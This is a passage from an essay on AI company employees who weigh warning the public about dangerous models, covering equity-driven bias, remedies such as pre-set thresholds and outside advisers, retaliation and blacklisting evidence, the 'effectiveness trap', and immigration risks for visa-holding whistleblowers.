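But sincere people can be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on 21 May. His spending is excellent evidence that he believed the prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction any more likely to be true. AI researchers have far better grounds for their fears, but we should judge their warnings by those grounds, which would be just as good if the researchers had kept all their shares.

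An employee's sacrifice is some indirect evidence of the danger she warns about, because it suggests that she is honest. If we already trust her judgment and doubt only her honesty, the sacrifice should make us take the danger more seriously. It helps less when everyone accepts that she is honest but disagrees about how to interpret a test.

The number of people who saw the same evidence also matters. Suppose 20 employees examine a safe model, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous enough to warn the public. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 64 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The public hears a sincere warning but doesn't hear from the employees who looked at the same results and weren't worried.

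Those 19 may also have shares, so their silence isn't strong evidence that the model is safe. It would be more useful to know what they would say if they had nothing to lose by speaking.

Hubinger's reply is in one way better evidence than Coxon's resignation, because it could harm his own interests. He still worked for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to investors, when he said publicly that it had no plan for its most serious problem. American courts generally refuse to hear second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that damage the speaker, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. Hubinger shared Coxon's view of the danger but stayed in his job, so they disagreed about what an employee should do about it.

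### Pressures to exaggerate a danger

An employee can also have an interest in believing that a model is more dangerous than it is. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini, and he gave a series of interviews. Nothing suggests that he was looking for fame, but the next person to consider resigning knows that an alarming statement can attract a huge audience that a cautious one probably wouldn't. Some governments also pay informants, so an employee can stand to gain money from making a serious accusation.

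Loyalty can also distort an employee's judgment. Many people who work on AI safety have friends, partners and former colleagues who think advanced AI may kill everyone. One who decides that a frightening test result was a false alarm may lose standing with the people she most respects. She may find that harder than losing money, especially if she is already rich.

What she gave up may also affect her judgment after she leaves. In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills asked women to join a discussion group, and made some of them read embarrassing words aloud first. Those women rated the deliberately dull discussion more interesting than the others did. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson later got a similar result using electric shocks. Someone who has given up a career over a danger may likewise find it painful to conclude that the danger was small.

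That pressure is strongest after the decision, so what she wrote before leaving is better evidence than what she says a year later. If Ana's emails from the week of the test show that she already thought the result was serious, a critic can't explain her view as a way of justifying her exit.

Equity can even give a company's employees a reason to talk up danger. Huamani reports that skeptics think AI companies warn about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. Investors may well want to own part of something that could transform the world. An employee with equity might therefore be comfortable saying that AI in general is terrifying, but much less comfortable saying that a recent test failed and her manager hid it.

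Nobody knows whether these pressures are stronger or weaker than the financial pressure from equity, so we can't assume that they cancel out. The net pressure on someone like Ana, who has $19 million at stake and a job she likes, is probably towards silence. It may well be towards speaking out for an employee who has few shares and has told all her friends that she would resign over a failed test.

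### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to disclose the conflict. If Ana tells everyone that she owns $20 million in shares, they can discount her reassurances. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found a problem with this remedy. They asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. They paid some advisers when those people's estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high.

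| | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser gains from accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than when nobody told them about the conflict.

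The advisers in this experiment couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. In a 2014 paper, *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one, and those who would have to disclose it turned it down more often. Requiring staff to declare their shares before approving a model might therefore help if it led a company to give the decision to people who hold none. From the declaration alone, the public would learn that Ana may be biased, but not by how much.

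Knowing about bias doesn't help much either. In further experiments with the Texas lawsuit, explaining self-serving bias to the students beforehand didn't bring their guesses closer together, because they expected the bias to affect their opponents rather than themselves. Having them list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $22,000 to $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. Before Ana dismisses the hidden test, she could spend an hour writing the best case that it was right.

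Outside advice can help if the adviser has no stake in the answer. Another engineer at Ana's company understands the test but probably owns shares too. An academic friend may be impartial but have no right to see the result. A lawyer can discuss it confidentially. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has also offered a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Ana should describe the evidence before giving her own view, because an adviser who knows her view may be reluctant to contradict it.

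She can also write down in advance what would make her act, so that she can't quietly play down the result when it arrives. For example, she might decide before a test that she will tell the board if the model completes a cyberattack without help in two out of five attempts, and go to the regulator if the board does nothing within three days.

Medical research offers some evidence for this approach. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register in advance which outcome they would measure, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, but it is plausible that some earlier researchers chose the outcome that looked best.

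A written threshold has weaknesses. Ana may already be biased when she sets it, and she may not anticipate the danger that turns up. She may have a good reason to revise it, for instance if she learns that someone set up the test incorrectly, but she should have to persuade someone else that the reason is good.

Selling her shares early would remove Ana's financial conflict, but she may not be able to sell. Ho called himself "stuck" with his $700,000. After a sale, Ana would still have her salary, her friends at work and her pride in the model. The participants in Moore and his colleagues' experiment had no shares either, and working for one side was enough to bias them.

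Pledging shares to charity does less to protect an employee's judgment than it seems to, because she still wants the price to stay high, especially if the company will match her gift three to one. She may even find it easier to keep quiet for a charity's benefit than for her own. In experiments by Scott Wiltermuth (2011), people were more likely to cheat when they split the gains with someone else, even a stranger, than when they kept everything. Donating the shares is safer once the charity has sold them, because a fall in the price then hurts neither her nor the charity.

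None of these remedies is reliable on its own. Ana would probably do best to combine a threshold written before the test, an outside adviser who sees the evidence first, and regular sales of her shares when she has nothing to hide. The first two would take her a few hours.

### Responsibility for a sincere mistake

Suppose Ana does none of this, talks herself into believing that the test was flawed, and says nothing. If the model then kills people, she can truthfully say she thought it was safe.

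The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford considered a similar case in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts whether it is seaworthy, but repairs would be expensive, so he reminds himself that it has survived many storms and that Providence will surely protect the passengers. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

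Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was seaworthy on the evidence he had. He added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Most people would agree that the owner's sincerity doesn't clear him.

But the shipowner knew he had doubts and deliberately pushed them away, while motivated reasoning is usually less conscious. The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy only if she is to blame for her ignorance, which generally requires that she knowingly did something wrong earlier. If Ana never noticed that she was judging the evidence unevenly, it is hard to identify when she could have knowingly done wrong.

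Other philosophers think this excuses too many people. If a man forgets to pick up his child because he is absorbed in a football match, his forgetting may show that he cares too little about her, even though he didn't decide to neglect her. On this view, Ana is to blame if she would have checked the test more carefully had her own children been at risk.

We may be able to judge Ana without settling that dispute, because she can know she has a conflict of interest without noticing her bias. She knows how many shares she owns and what would happen to them if the test were right. A surgeon who knows his eyesight is failing and doesn't have it checked is responsible for what he later fails to see, even though he didn't choose to miss it. If Ana understood her position and took no precautions, even Rosen and Zimmerman could blame her for that earlier choice, provided she realised it was wrong.

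Her silence was also wrong in itself if the evidence was strong enough to require a warning. Her mistaken belief can at most excuse it, and the excuse is weak because she could easily have avoided the mistake. She might argue that morality can't require her to give up $19 million, but it can surely require her to write down a threshold and call an impartial expert, which would take an afternoon.

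If she took those precautions and still reached the wrong answer, we should blame her very little. She would have done about as well as anyone in her position could, and the fault would lie mainly with the managers who hid the result and the company that let people with so much to lose judge its models. The same standard applies to an employee who raises a false alarm. If she asked an independent expert, looked for innocent explanations and described her evidence accurately, she made an honest mistake. If she had already drafted her resignation post and so ignored a colleague who could have explained the result, she is partly to blame for the harm the alarm does.

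## Retaliation and exclusion from the industry

Suppose Ana takes every precaution against bias and still believes the test. If she speaks up, the company may fire her, and other AI companies may then refuse to hire her. Nobody has followed a representative group of AI employees who gave warnings, so she can't look up the odds. In studies of other industries, the share of whistleblowers who suffered retaliation, meaning harm from an employer because they raised a concern, ranged from about a fifth to four fifths.

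### Studies from other industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases picked at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Employers clearly retaliated against 17 of the whistleblowers (57 percent). They may have retaliated against three more, which would raise the share to 67 percent, but the record has gaps. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, followed by unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats.

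Whistleblowing harmed people's careers less often than that, in 43 to 57 percent of cases. It made little difference in 23 to 40 percent and helped in 17 to 30 percent. Beri and Baker's example of someone it helped is Erin Brockovich, who earned $2.5 million from her case against a Californian power company and became a well-known campaigner. But she never worked for the company, so it couldn't fire her.

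The lists contain only people who became famous, mostly for warnings that worked. That could distort the results in either direction. A cruel dismissal makes a good news story, so famous cases may involve more retaliation than usual. But fame brings book contracts and speaking invitations, which most whistleblowers never get.

Two older studies found worse treatment. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of them, and ten of these employees hid their identity. Of the other 17, 82 percent lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. In an earlier version of the study, which Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes, the researchers wrote that the whistleblowers "alleged" this treatment, so the figure may depend heavily on their own accounts.

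*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 people who had helped the US government win fraud cases against drug makers. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused, and 18 of those said the company had pressured them. Five reported losing their jobs and five reported being blackballed. One said he had found a new job but lost it after his old company telephoned his new employer. By the end, only two of the 22 still worked in the pharmaceutical industry.

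That last number doesn't distinguish people who chose to leave their field from people who had no choice. Everyone in the study received a share of the money the government recovered, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, so some could afford to leave.

A much larger study offers more encouraging evidence about whistleblowers' later careers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the same US fraud law. Their employers retaliated in 79 percent of cases and fired the employee in more than a third. But among 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, the average whistleblower found a new job in about a year, and 52 percent of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. About a third of the 89 changed industry.

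Dey and colleagues also estimated that whistleblowers earned 7 to 9 percent less than similar coworkers, even ten years later. They inferred income from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a large salary but kept her house would show no loss. The 89 profiles may also make the outcomes look better than they were, because people whose careers have collapsed have less reason to keep a profile up to date.

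| | People studied | Retaliation | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% | Harmed in 43–57% of cases |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees in large frauds | 82% | Many reported having to change industry |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 drug company insiders | 82% | 2 of 22 stayed in the industry |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud | 79% | 52% of next jobs equal or better |

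All four studies concern serious accusations that ended in court or in the news. In a 2011 survey of ordinary US workers, summarised by the CFA Institute, only 22 percent of those who had reported wrongdoing said they suffered retaliation.

The gap could arise even if the risk were the same everywhere. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and their employers punish 200 of them. If half of those 200 sue or go to the press, but only 5 percent of the other 800 do, outsiders will see 140 cases. Employers retaliated in 100 of them, or 71 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent. Something like this probably happened in the drug company cases. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers had set out to bring a fraud suit, and some of the others had first gone to a lawyer about unfair treatment at work.

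The studies also count different things. Kesselheim and colleagues include attempts to buy an employee's silence with a promotion, which is improper but doesn't harm her career. Dyck and colleagues point out a bias in the opposite direction. People who expect the worst treatment tend to keep quiet, so those who speak up may be treated less harshly than the silent ones would have been.

Ana would be making a grave accusation under her own name, so the high figures are a better guide for her than the 22 percent. She should expect retaliation but has much less reason to expect permanent ruin. However, an employee with skills that only a few companies want may find it harder to start again than a drug salesman would.

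### People who spoke up in AI

AIWI, the nonprofit that documented Kokotajlo's case, has published accounts of six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies. Three of them founded organisations that work on AI accountability, according to AIWI's summary. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Shane Jones, who told US regulators that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, still works at Microsoft.

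Lukasz Krupski, who prepared cars for delivery at a Tesla service centre in Norway, has fared worst. He raised safety concerns, including about the company's self-driving technology, and Tesla dismissed him in 2021, as AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski* recounts. He has since won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he can't find work.

Six people are too few to estimate a rate, and AIWI chose them from more than 70 cases without asking the companies for their side. Most of the six worked for large technology firms rather than companies that mainly build advanced AI. Founding a nonprofit is also poor evidence that the industry would have taken someone back. Founding one takes donors and a reputation, which a researcher at a famous laboratory can get more easily than a service engineer.

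Two recent dismissals involved people who worked on safety at leading AI companies. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports Kim's claim that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures Kim pressed for on the company's chatbot, Grok. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to company leaders.

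These are allegations in a lawsuit, and neither company had responded to them when the news broke. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, named Kim its president.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. She had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee. She told the Wall Street Journal that this was "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

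In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) present her dismissal as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. They campaign for stronger protection, so they have a reason to see a pattern. Still, they are right that her colleagues may conclude it was retaliation and keep quiet, whatever the company's reason was.

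A dismissal soon after an objection is weak evidence of retaliation if the employee objects every month, because any dismissal would then closely follow an objection. The timing is better evidence when she rarely objects, or when the dismissal prevents something specific. If Kim can show that Ba knew about the presentation and had no other reason to act that week, his case will be much stronger than if he relies on timing alone.

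Most insiders who have spoken out recently have tried to avoid these risks by staying anonymous. AIWI found 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI. According to one, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who had had access to leaked information.

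### Blacklisting or fear of it

There is plenty of evidence that AI company employees are afraid of speaking out, but nobody has published evidence that the companies share a blacklist. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that some of its signatories feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry" (quoted in The Verge Today). An insider whom AIWI interviewed for *Call on AI Companies* expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

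Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI and Coventry University designed to find out what stops staff at six leading AI companies from speaking up. Even good results would measure employees' expectations, though, which may be wrong. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that over 90 percent of the insiders AIWI asked couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. People who know so little about the help available may also know little about the risks.

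The lack of evidence of blacklisting isn't very reassuring, because an effective blacklist is secret. In 2009 British officials raided the Consulting Association, which kept files on more than 3,000 construction workers for over 40 building companies. Some of the workers had only complained about safety. Until the raid, a bricklayer who kept losing jobs could only guess why. In the 2000s, Apple, Google and several other technology companies also colluded over hiring, secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's staff.

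Neither example shows that AI companies are doing this now, and the companies have a strong reason not to. They compete fiercely for researchers, so a company that ignored the list could hire excellent people its rivals had turned away.

But AI companies could exclude Ana without any agreement, because each has its own reason to avoid someone who might expose it. Suppose six companies want her skills, and each has a 70 percent chance of rejecting her because of her warning. The chance that all six reject her is about 12 percent (0.7^6) if they decide independently, but it could be as high as 70 percent if they all rely on the same rumour about her. A rumour is more likely to reach all six if the industry is relatively tight-knit, as Beri and Baker describe it, though their evidence is mostly one former insider's account of San Francisco gossip.

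A study could test for exclusion by comparing people who spoke publicly with colleagues who held similar jobs and left at the same time but said nothing publicly. If those who spoke got fewer interviews at other AI companies, that would be good evidence of exclusion, even if the companies had not shared information about them.

### Losing one's field

Whistleblowing can harm a person's health and family life as well as their income. Thirteen of the 26 people in the drug company study reported stress-related illness, and six reported divorce or other serious family trouble. The average case took almost five years. Dey and colleagues found no meaningful difference in divorces between whistleblowers and similar colleagues, so divorce may be less typical than the interviews suggest. Most of the 26 still thought they had done something important.

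An AI researcher may also lose the ability to do her work. A historian without a university can still read and write, but someone who studies the most capable models needs access to them and to the computers that run them. If she is away for two years, much of what she knows will be out of date.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that losing the work one lives for is different from an ordinary loss. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he pointed out that most of our desires, such as wanting lunch tomorrow, assume we will be alive to satisfy them. Other commitments, which he called ground projects, give us a reason to want to be alive, such as bringing up a child or finishing a life's work. Williams argued that it can be unreasonable to expect someone to give up a ground project for the impartial good, because without it she may have no reason to care about being in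 the world.

Losing a field can be a graver sacrifice than losing money. Lost money can be restored, but no payment can give a scientist back the discoveries she would have made. Some employees are presumably not working for the salary, such as one who sold $20 million of shares last year and still comes to the office every day.

But Williams also thought that most people have a web of projects, and that their lives lose meaning only when they lose most of them. Someone who can never train another large model may still have her family and a subject she cares about. She may even be able to continue her project elsewhere, as Kim has. The argument applies much less strongly to Ben, who joined four months ago, unless he had spent years working towards the job.

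Other people have ground projects too, and they will lose all of them if the model kills them. If Ana counts the lost meaning of her work in the cost test, she also has to count the meaning the public would lose, not just their years of life.

A project can also be dangerous in itself. The American physician Walter Freeman spent much of his career performing thousands of lobotomies, operations that cut connections in the brain to treat mental illness. In 1967, his hospital stopped him from operating after another patient died. The work may well have given his life its purpose, but that did not justify letting him continue.

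It matters how a warning would end Ana's career. If a regulator reads it and shuts down her life's work, she loses something precious, but she had no right to put strangers at risk by pursuing it. If rival companies refuse to hire her because she was honest, they take away work she could have done safely. That loss should count in full, and it may be the largest she faces.

How much a duty to warn conflicts with an employee's project also depends on what that project is. An engineer who wants above all to build the most powerful model may have to choose between that and her duty. A safety researcher's project is to keep people safe, and hiding a failed test defeats it as surely as losing her job would.

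### Keeping quiet to keep influence

A safety researcher might reply that she can protect more people by staying, because if she speaks out, the company will fire her or stop inviting her to meetings, and someone less careful will take over. This worry seems to be common. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a government-commissioned report on AI company employees' concerns, and Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag* mentions their fear of losing influence if they speak out.

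The argument holds only if the researcher has real influence over safety decisions, she would probably lose it by speaking, her replacement would do less good with it, and she could achieve more later than a warning could achieve now.

All four could be true. In the earlier example, Ana's public statement would save 20 lives on average. Suppose she would work on five more models, each with the same 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people. Each model would kill 1,000 people on average, so she could save as many lives by staying silent if she cut the danger of each one by 0.4 percent more than her replacement would. If there is only a 50 percent chance that speaking would end her influence, she would need to cut it by 0.8 percent more, which isn't much to expect of a good safety researcher.

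But these numbers are easy to invent and hard to check. The best evidence would be a record of decisions she changed, such as a release the company delayed because of her objections. It would also help to know what happened to colleagues who spoke openly. Neel Nanda signed *A Right to Warn* under his own name and still works at Google DeepMind, according to AIWI, and Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon. Neither revealed a hidden test, but their cases are evidence against the assumption that any public criticism ends a career at a lab.

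A researcher can also lose influence while saving it for later. AIWI reports that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in under two years. If Kim's account is true, he lost his job for trying to use his influence inside the company, before saying anything in public.

Ana has particular reason to doubt her influence, because her managers have already ignored the internal reports on the most important question so far. If she can't stop the release of a model that failed a safety test, she needs a better reason than "they listen to me" to expect her influence to work next time. She might have one if, for example, the board is about to replace her manager with someone who trusts her.

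James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia in the White House and the State Department, described the same reasoning among officials who doubted the Vietnam War. In "How Could Vietnam Happen?" (1968), he called it the "effectiveness trap". Officials gave way on each decision so that they would still have a say in the next. Those who did object in meetings had little effect because everyone expected them to object. President Johnson reportedly greeted his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

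An AI company can likewise make a habit of letting its safety staff object, releasing the model anyway and telling the public how many safety staff it employs. Their presence and their public silence then make the company look more careful than it is.

The reasoning is also dangerous because it can lead a researcher to the same conclusion however her company behaves, which means she isn't basing that conclusion on the company's conduct. If the company is fairly careful, she can say that a public fight would waste her influence on a minor problem, and if it is reckless, she can say that it needs careful people more than ever.

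In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Williams objects to the utilitarian view that George should obviously accept, because it treats his deepest convictions as just one more item in the sum. A safety researcher may keep her job and still lose her ground project if she spends years helping to conceal what she joined the company to prevent.

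Even if Ana can do more good inside the company, she is justified in staying silent only as far as her influence requires, so she could still report confidentially to a regulator. If she stays, she ought to be able to name a decision she expects to change and a date by which she expects to have changed it. If that date passes and the company has released another model over her objections, she no longer has the influence that was supposed to justify her silence.

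## Employees whose right to stay in the country depends on the job

If the company fires Ana or Ben for speaking up, they can look for work until their savings run out. Chen, the engineer on an H-1B visa, may have 60 days to look. His wife and child must leave when he does, unless they find another basis for staying.

### The sixty days after dismissal

When an H-1B worker's job ends early, US rules allow him a grace period of up to 60 days, or until his permitted stay expires if that is sooner. Fragomen's *DHS Proposes Eliminating Discretionary 60-Day Nonimmigrant Grace Period* (2026), a bulletin from an immigration law firm, explains that it also covers his dependants and applies whether he resigned or the company dismissed him. It normally starts the day after the last day for which the company pays him, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following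 an Employment Termination*. If Chen's last paid day were 7 December 2026, he would have until 5 February 2027. The grace period doesn't allow him to work, although his wife may keep her own job if she has a work permit.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides visa petitions, used to tell workers who lost their jobs that they had options besides leaving the country. Its guidance, *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), is now archived as out of date, but the grace period is still in force. Chen could apply for student or visitor status, which would give him more time but usually no right to work.

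A new sponsor would be much better. Petitions to change employer don't count towards the annual limit on H-1B visas, according to Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*, and Chen could start work as soon as the new company filed one. But the company first needs the Labor Department to certify his pay and conditions, which takes about a week, so he would need an offer at least that long before his time runs out. In the study by Dey and colleagues, the average whistleblower took about a year to find a new job. AI engineers may find one faster, but Chen could still have to leave the country if a rival company took three months to decide whether to hire him.

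Chen can't be sure of the 60 days, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, may shorten or refuse the grace period. The law firm Fragomen reports that refusals have become more common in recent months, while *DHS Strikes Again* (2026), from the law firm Seyfarth, still described them as rare. USCIS doesn't decide whether the grace period applied until it rules on a later application, so Chen would spend those weeks not knowing whether he was entitled to them.

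In September 2026 DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. The public could comment until 10 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), and nothing changes until DHS publishes a final rule. DHS wants to tie visas directly to jobs again and to reduce its officers' workload. It estimates that officers have had to consider the grace period in more than 1.9 million cases since the 2018 fiscal year (Manifest Law, 2026).

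Without the grace period, Chen would generally lose his status the day after his job ended. H-1B employers also have to tell the government immediately when they dismiss someone, so the company that fired him would in effect choose the day the government could start to deport him. In *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Shen (2026) opposes the change for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, partly because the grace period makes a single job loss less likely to separate a family immediately.

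A company that dismisses an H-1B worker early must offer to pay the worker's reasonable travel costs home, but it doesn't have to pay for a spouse or children.

### The green card application

Chen has a pending green card application, which could be at any of several stages. An employer usually starts by asking the Labor Department to certify that no suitable American worker is available. The employer then files a petition for the employee, who joins a queue because the law limits how many green cards go to people born in any one country. Someone born in India may wait more than ten years. When the employee reaches the front of the queue, he files the final application, usually with his family.

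| Stage when the company fires Chen | What happens to the application |
|---|---|
| Labor Department still certifying the job | A new employer has to start again |
| Petition approved less than 180 days ago | The company can cancel it by withdrawing; Chen keeps his place in the queue, but a new employer has to file again |
| Petition approved at least 180 days ago | Withdrawal no longer cancels it; Chen keeps his place and can extend his H-1B past the usual six years, but a new employer still has to file again |
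| Final application pending less than 180 days | It will probably fail if the company withdraws its petition |
| Final application pending at least 180 days | Chen can usually stay and take a similar job elsewhere |
| Green card granted | The company can't take it away |

Some leading researchers can petition for themselves, and dismissal doesn't end those applications. Others would lose years of progress if they were dismissed. Chen should therefore find out which row describes him before deciding that speaking would be too great a sacrifice.

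If an employee filed his final application 150 days ago, most of the immigration risk will disappear in 30 days. He could reasonably wait that long if the danger were a year away, but not if the company releases the model on Friday.

### The $100,000 fee

The White House's September 2025 proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, required a $100,000 payment with new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, USCIS clarified the next month that the fee doesn't apply to a change of employer for someone already in the country. So Chen's new sponsor wouldn't owe the fee if USCIS approved an ordinary transfer.

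*Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a federal judge voided the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in July. USCIS then stopped collecting the fee but said it planned to resume if the courts allowed it, according to AILA (2026), the immigration lawyers' association. Anderson (2026) writes in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that President Trump renewed the fee in September even though it was still blocked. Another court has upheld the fee, and the law firm Littler notes that an appeal in that case is also pending.

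If the fee returns, it could still affect Chen. When someone has fallen out of status, USCIS may approve a new employer's petition but require the worker to collect the visa from a consulate abroad. According to Manifest Law's *2026 update on Trump’s $100K fee on H-1B applicants*, the fee can apply in that situation even to people already in the country. Without a grace period, a gap of a few days between jobs could put Chen in that position. A rich AI company might pay $100,000 for an engineer it wanted, but a small safety nonprofit probably couldn't.

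DHS has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). It would apply only to petitions that count towards the annual limit, so an ordinary transfer between employers would not incur it.

Travelling abroad to collect a visa is risky in itself. Allyn (2025), in *Apple, Google tell workers on visas to avoid leaving the U.S*, reports that both companies told some visa holders not to travel because consulates had delays of up to several months. Applicants also faced checks of up to five years of their social media. If Chen's warning were a viral post, the officer deciding his case would probably see it.

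### Other visas and Britain

The grace period also covers O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, and L-1 visas, for staff a multinational transfers from an office abroad. An O-1 researcher can move to a new sponsor but must wait for approval before starting work. An L-1 visa only allows work within the same corporate group, so an engineer who loses that job needs a different kind of visa. If she has never held an H-1B, she may have to enter the annual lottery for one.

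Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, treats most sponsored staff similarly. When an employer reports that a job has ended, the Home Office usually cuts the worker's Skilled Worker visa to 60 days, and the worker can't start another sponsored job until the Home Office approves a new application. But a leading researcher may qualify for a Global Talent visa, which isn't tied to an employer, so she could lose her job for warning the public and still stay in the country.

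### Protection against retaliation

US law forbids employers to punish H-1B workers for reporting breaches of the H-1B programme's rules, such as an employer paying less than the wage it promised the Labor Department. A worker who reasonably believes there has been a breach can report it to the company or anyone else. If he then loses his job and has credible documents showing retaliation, USCIS may overlook the gap in his status and let him move to a new employer.

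None of these immigration protections covers a report about a dangerous model. An engineer who reports that his company underpaid him by $10,000 therefore has better immigration protection than one who reports that his company hid a failed safety test. California's SB 53 may protect the second engineer's job, but a California court can't extend a federal visa.

USCIS can also grant a one-year work permit to someone who has an approved petition, is still in the green card queue and faces compelling circumstances. Its examples of such circumstances include retaliation by an employer, regardless of what the employee reported. But USCIS may refuse, and anyone who works on this permit gives up their H-1B status. In June 2026 DHS (2026) proposed to restrict discretionary work permits more generally, though it said assisting law enforcement might count in an applicant's favour.

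In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy in work for AIWI and a think tank, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). They want the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act to count it as retaliation when a company withdraws or doesn't renew an employee's visa petition because of a protected disclosure. An employee who credibly showed DHS that this had put his immigration status at risk would get permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while his complaint was pending.

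The main reason is that a government investigation can easily take longer than 60 days, and a favorable outcome is little use to someone who has already had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect employees when they file a complaint rather than when they win it. They borrow this design from the POWER Act, an earlier bill to protect immigrant workers. The bill is a useful model for drafting, but Congress never passed it, so it is weak evidence that the design works.

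Someone who expected to lose his job anyway might file a complaint just to stay longer. The proposal guards against this by requiring documents that show both the disclosure and what the employer then did. But this requirement makes it hard for an employee to claim protection while staying anonymous, and it lets DHS, which wants to abolish the grace period, decide what is credible.

The draft also has two gaps that matter to Chen. It protects "the covered individual" but doesn't mention his wife or child, so he could win two years to fight his case and still have to send his family home. And it wouldn't restore a failed green card application, although Gitau and colleagues worry about employees losing years of progress towards permanent residence.

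### Evidence about visa holders

The leading AI companies don't publish how many of their staff depend on visas. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States. Many of them may since have become permanent residents or citizens, so the figure shows only that the number of visa holders could be large.

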